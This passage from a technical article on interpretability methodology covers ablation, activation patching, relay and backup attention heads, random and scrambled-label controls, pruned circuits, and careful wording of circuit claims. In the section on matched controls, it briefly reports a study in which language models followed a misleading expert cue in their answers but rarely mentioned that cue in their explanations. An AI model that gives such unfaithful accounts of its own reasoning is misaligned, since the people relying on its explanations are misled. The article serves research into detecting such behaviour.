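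Removing head 1.3 alone lowered the logit difference on top-quark jets by 1.47, close to the 1.49 drop from removing the most important head. Removing a relay in the strict sense should do little damage. But the drop doesn't show that the head is a bottleneck, because Rai and Ganguly measured it only on top-quark jets. Removing a head that pushed every jet towards "top quark" by the same amount would produce the same drop, even though that head wouldn't help tell the classes apart.

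The evidence for redundancy may come from a coding error. For all four pairs of circuit heads that share a layer, the reported damage from removing both heads matches the damage from removing one of them, to within about 0.001. The reported damage from removing heads 0.1 and 0.2 together, for instance, was 0.732, the same as from removing head 0.2 alone, although removing head 0.1 alone caused about 1.51. The code probably left one head of each pair switched on.

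Rai and Ganguly also found that patching head 0.1 changes the outputs of the three supposed relays. This is good evidence that they read its signal, or something computed from it. But the astronomy model shows that a large change in a receiving head's output can have very little effect on the answer.

### What the tests can miss

Patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but misses any that encode only that the answer should be a country. They recommend using prompts with small differences to explore what a component does. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies every part of the proposed mechanism.

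A different corrupted prompt can change which heads appear to matter. On the Alice and Bob task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 5.5 has the second-largest removal effect when the corrupted prompt contains three different names. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead, a name still repeats, and the head drops out of the top 26. The choice of prompt also affects how closely insertion and removal agree. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.92 with swapped names and 0.51 with three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was only 0.15. The interaction tends to be small when switching between the prompts barely changes the network's activations, so close agreement between insertion and removal may reflect very similar prompts rather than the absence of a backup.

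Restoring connections can also miss part of a route. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the early head and from "Peace" to the later neuron is enough to recover the answer. But to keep the answer in a clean run while corrupting everything else, we also have to leave the connection from the head to the neuron intact. A researcher who stopped after restoring the first two connections would have a cross-section of the circuit but miss this third one.

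Trying every set of components is impossible, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets and each extra head doubles the number. Removing more components also does not always do more damage, so a search cannot rely on that pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit push the output towards the wrong name, so removing them as well recovers some of the logit difference. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports a similar difficulty for searches that add one head at a time, in which 17% to 31% of the tested additions made the combined score worse.

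Removing a component can be enough to show that it is a bottleneck on the tested prompts, and identifying one backup is enough to show that a component is a relay. Showing that a component is inert is much harder, because some untested combination of removals might still reveal a role for it.

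## Checking whether a claimed role holds, and how to word it

Suppose a head passes the tests for a relay on "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Copying its output from the plural prompt into the singular one switches the verb to "are". The reverse copy changes nothing by itself, but it worsens the model's prediction once we hold a second head fixed. These results support calling the head a relay on those two prompts, but they don't show that it relays the plural. The prompts also differ in one word and in the right answer, so the head may carry the word "keys" or a preference for "are". On other text, it may do something unrelated to verbs.

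### Moving the signal into other prompts

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for this kind of error in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke first found heads whose ablation damaged one type of question, such as arithmetic or clock times, more than other types. Probes could read task information from these heads. For many of them, restoring the head's ordinary output on the tokens of the same prompt repaired most of the damage. This repair is weaker evidence than it seems, because restoring the output at every token undoes the ablation. Restoring it at only some tokens shows where the head's output matters but doesn't show what the output contains.

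The harder test copies a head's output from a source prompt into a target prompt that asks for a different operation. Say the source asks for the time three hours after 5:00, and the target asks for the time three hours before it. A head that carries "after" should push the answer from 2:00 towards 8:00. This is the insertion test from the previous section, but Quirke adds controls for other things the head might carry:

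| Control | Where the copied output comes from | What an equally large effect would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | A differently worded prompt that asks for the target's own operation | The operation didn't cause the change |
| Same answer | A prompt with the answer 8:00 but another operation, such as two hours before 10:00 | The head carried the answer, or something linked to it |
| Same prompt | The target itself | The patching procedure disturbs the model |
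| Matched random | A random change of the same size | Any disturbance would have had this effect |

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by 1.875 nats, against at most 0.486 for other types of question. Restoring the leading head's output on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. Copying that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. This doesn't show that the head transfers "after", because copying between prompts with the same computation raised it by 1.338. The head is in the first layer, where its only input is the tokens themselves, so it probably copied a blend of the source prompt's words.

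Quirke tabulates eight heads or groups of heads that mattered while the model was reading the prompt. None passed the transfer test. Their effects were close to zero, in the wrong direction, or no larger than those of the controls. The full set of controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head lacks the content, because the target prompt still contains "before" and other heads still read it. Quirke tested this with a function vector, a direction that is averaged from worked examples and makes a model perform a task. Adding one to Qwen raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open, but the rate stayed at 0% on prompts that stated the opposite task.

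A relay is especially likely to fail this way because another route also carries the signal. Inserting A's signal works in the example circuit because nothing in the x = 0 run opposes it. A fairer transfer test for a suspected relay would copy the outputs of the relay and its backup together, or use a target that doesn't specify the content, such as "The sheep near the gate" when the content is whether the subject is plural.

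Ablating the component on different tasks also helps test its claimed role. Quirke's screening identified head 23.12 as Qwen's leading arithmetic head. On a larger set of 120 arithmetic prompts, ablating the head lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, but it also lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points on other tasks, mostly clock times. Quirke describes the head as supporting the model's answer, which fits these results better than calling it an "arithmetic head".

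### Matched random components and scrambled labels

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model explaining its answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence in which a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the cue in their explanations.

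In preliminary work with another kind of cue, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect. That was 2.85 times as much as random sets of the same size, matched for layer and component type, recovered. When Eftekharizadeh scored the experiment over the full token sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component alone reproduced 104% of the effect.

The 24 components may still matter for the answer, although the original result came from only 35 questions. But they account for the effect under only one of the two readouts. A researcher therefore has to name the readout and rerun the matched controls whenever the readout changes.

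Random components are a less useful control when an experiment copies activations between runs, because any copied activation can disturb the model. Eftekharizadeh copied component outputs from the answering run into the explaining run, which changed a measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying them from a run where the expert had endorsed a different wrong option changed it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert had named.

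Eftekharizadeh tested directions in the residual stream by refitting them after scrambling the labels. In Llama-3.2-3B, the original direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95. Erasing it had only 0.28% of the effect on the explanation that changing the cue had, but this was reliably more than the effect of erasing a random direction with similar geometry. Erasing the direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the original direction's effect, so a researcher who used only the random direction for comparison would have reported a success.

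Llama-3.2-1B passed one version of this test, but the edit along the real direction was nearly three times as large as the edit along the scrambled one, so size alone could explain the pass. Scaling two directions to the same length doesn't ensure edits of equal size, because the size of an edit also depends on how much of the activation lies along its direction.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks, where probes, feature attribution and circuit discovery have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own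 demonstration, a probe on an untrained language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success.

Results like these mainly cast doubt on the first half of a relay claim, that the component carries task information. A head with random weights still mixes the vectors of earlier tokens into later ones, so a probe may well detect from its output whether the subject is singular or plural. If it does, finding that information in a trained head is weak evidence that the head learned to carry it.

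The remedy is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with randomised weights. If b of B copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a researcher doesn't need hundreds of them.

Full randomisation is too easy a test for the part of the claim about what happens after removal, because an untrained network can't do subject-verb agreement and so has no behaviour for an ablation to damage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained checkpoint. A partly trained model that already gets agreement right would be a much better comparison.

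### Circuits chosen by ablating everything else

Some methods find a circuit by searching for a small set of components that performs the task when everything else is ablated. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested one such method on small transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. One test used a nonsense task, continuing prompts like "when leo went to the woods," with "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

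A commenter on Drori's post suspects that such searches succeed by choosing what to ablate. Suppose four components add 3, 2, −2 and −1 logits to the right answer's lead, for a total of 2. If we keep only the second, the lead is still 2 because the three ablated contributions sum to zero, so the one-component circuit looks perfect. A search over thousands of components has many such combinations to choose from.

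The commenter proposes ablating random subsets of the remaining components, or letting an adversary choose the most damaging subset. In this example, the adversary would ablate only the component that adds 3, and the lead would fall to −1. The adversary must use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, or it could break a sound circuit by exploiting noise on individual prompts.

This safeguard detects cancellation but not an idle backup. Suppose we keep S and R in the example circuit and ablate the rest. With A gone, R switches on and the full 1-point difference in y remains. The difference also remains if the adversary leaves A in place. S and R therefore pass, although R writes nothing in any ordinary run.

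We can catch that error by comparing each component's activations in the pruned and intact networks, as Drori did. One node responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names after pruning. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the prompt.

Another problem is that a circuit can fit the prompts used to find it but fail on new ones. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. On sentences where both people had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits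 that fitted the training sentences well, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences.

Keeping the normalisation denominators at their original values prevented normalisation from amplifying what pruning left behind. This led to larger circuits, but it improved performance on same-gender sentences in only one of two models.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

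S and A pass the adversarial test just as S and R do, so a search could return either pair. A researcher who got one pair from short sentences and the other from long ones might conclude that the network handles short and long sentences differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues call this error "phantom specialization".

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three per model for each of five conditions. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. Four conditions used words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the fifth was a mixed control. The circuits looked specialised because, in the largest model, only 27% of a circuit's connections on average appeared in all five conditions.

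Repeated extractions from the same band also differed, however. In that model, two circuits from the same band had 38.5% of their combined connections in common, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections unique to one condition to the core shared by all five, and calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the condition they came from

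This ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models. It would be far below 1 if the connections did something specific to their own band. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions reproduced at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

The same pipeline did detect a difference where one existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the models used different components for the two rules, and the circuits the pipeline extracted differed in both structure and function.

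The circuits for the copying task aren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the common-word circuits being smaller. This seems plausible, since rarer words may need connections that the search could safely drop for common ones.

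Repeated extraction helps find bottlenecks. If a circuit performs the task without a component, a working route avoids that component, so it isn't a bottleneck. A component that appears in every extraction, as S would in the example circuit, is worth testing as a bottleneck. The test has to keep only the connections that the search selected. Keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components can hide the absence of a necessary connection, and doing so raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 points.

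### The same head on ordinary text

Researchers usually discover a head through one task and name it after that task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined several heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text and concluded that a head's behaviour there "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". One head, known for measuring the width of a line of text, also connects the two tokens of a year, such as 1 and 776, and the pieces of long words. It attends strongly between the tokens of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, and this limit is unexplained.

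Another head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think it has one broader role, fetching content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they can't yet describe the role precisely enough to test it.

Artificial prompts can also make a role look clearer than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one city was foreign. In 98% of them, a head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, for instance, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia.

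"Rarely" is an impression based on a handful of heads and some earlier work, but the check is easy to repeat. Before naming a component after a task, a researcher can find the ordinary passages where ablating it harms performance most and see whether they involve that task.

### Results that would refute the claim

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, urged researchers to turn their intuitions into clear hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. With a relay claim, this means deciding in advance which results would make us withdraw it. For the head that supposedly relays the plural, any of these would do:

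- On sentences with new nouns, copying the head's output from plural sentences into singular ones favours "are" no more than copying it from other singular sentences.
- Copying its output from "is are is are is", where "are" is the right continuation for a different reason, has just as large an effect.
- Random heads from the same layer do equally well.
- Removing the head does no damage even when we also remove its supposed backup.

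Each criterion needs a numerical threshold. Eftekharizadeh required the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, judged by the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and set this rule before looking at the test data. Eftekharizadeh used one set of questions to develop the methods, a second to choose where to intervene, and a third for a single final test. The separation mattered for Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the cue direction had a small but statistically significant effect on the second set and none on the third.

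Eftekharizadeh treats a claim as "not established" when a control fails, because the signal may travel by a route the experiment didn't test. The researcher should then withdraw the claim without asserting its opposite. Exploratory work doesn't have to follow these rules, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts, provided the researcher presents the results as hypotheses.

### Wording the claim

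The table shows how evidence builds up about an imaginary head, H, and a possible backup, J. The measure is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after plural subjects, which averages 4 in the intact model.

| Evidence | What we may claim | Overstated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution alone | How much credit a named method gives the component | "H drives plural agreement." | "On these prompts, H directly adds 2 of the 4 logits by which 'are' leads. We have not tested whether the model needs it." |
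| One null ablation | Removing the component alone has little effect on this measure | "H is a relay, since the model works without it." | "Replacing H's output with its mean changed the lead by less than 0.2 logits, the smallest change we had decided would matter. We don't yet know why." |
| Joint ablation | The components matter more together than their single effects suggest | "H and J are copies of each other." | "Removing H and J together cost 1.9 logits, compared with 0.1 for the sum of the single effects and 0.2 for random pairs from the same layers. The model can absorb the loss of either head, but not of both." |
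| Two-way patching | The component is a relay or a bottleneck for the difference between these prompts | "H stores the subject's number." | "Copying H's plural output into the singular prompts closed 85% of the gap between them. The reverse copy closed 3%, unless we also changed J. On this template, H is a relay for whatever distinguishes the plural prompts, and J is its backup." |
| Transfer to new prompts, with controls | What the signal contains, within the range of prompts tested | "H is the model's plural head." | "In 300 new sentences, H's plural output favoured 'are' by 1.6 logits more than its singular output did, and by 1.4 more than its output from copying prompts that also continue with 'are'. We tested one model and have not examined what else H does." |
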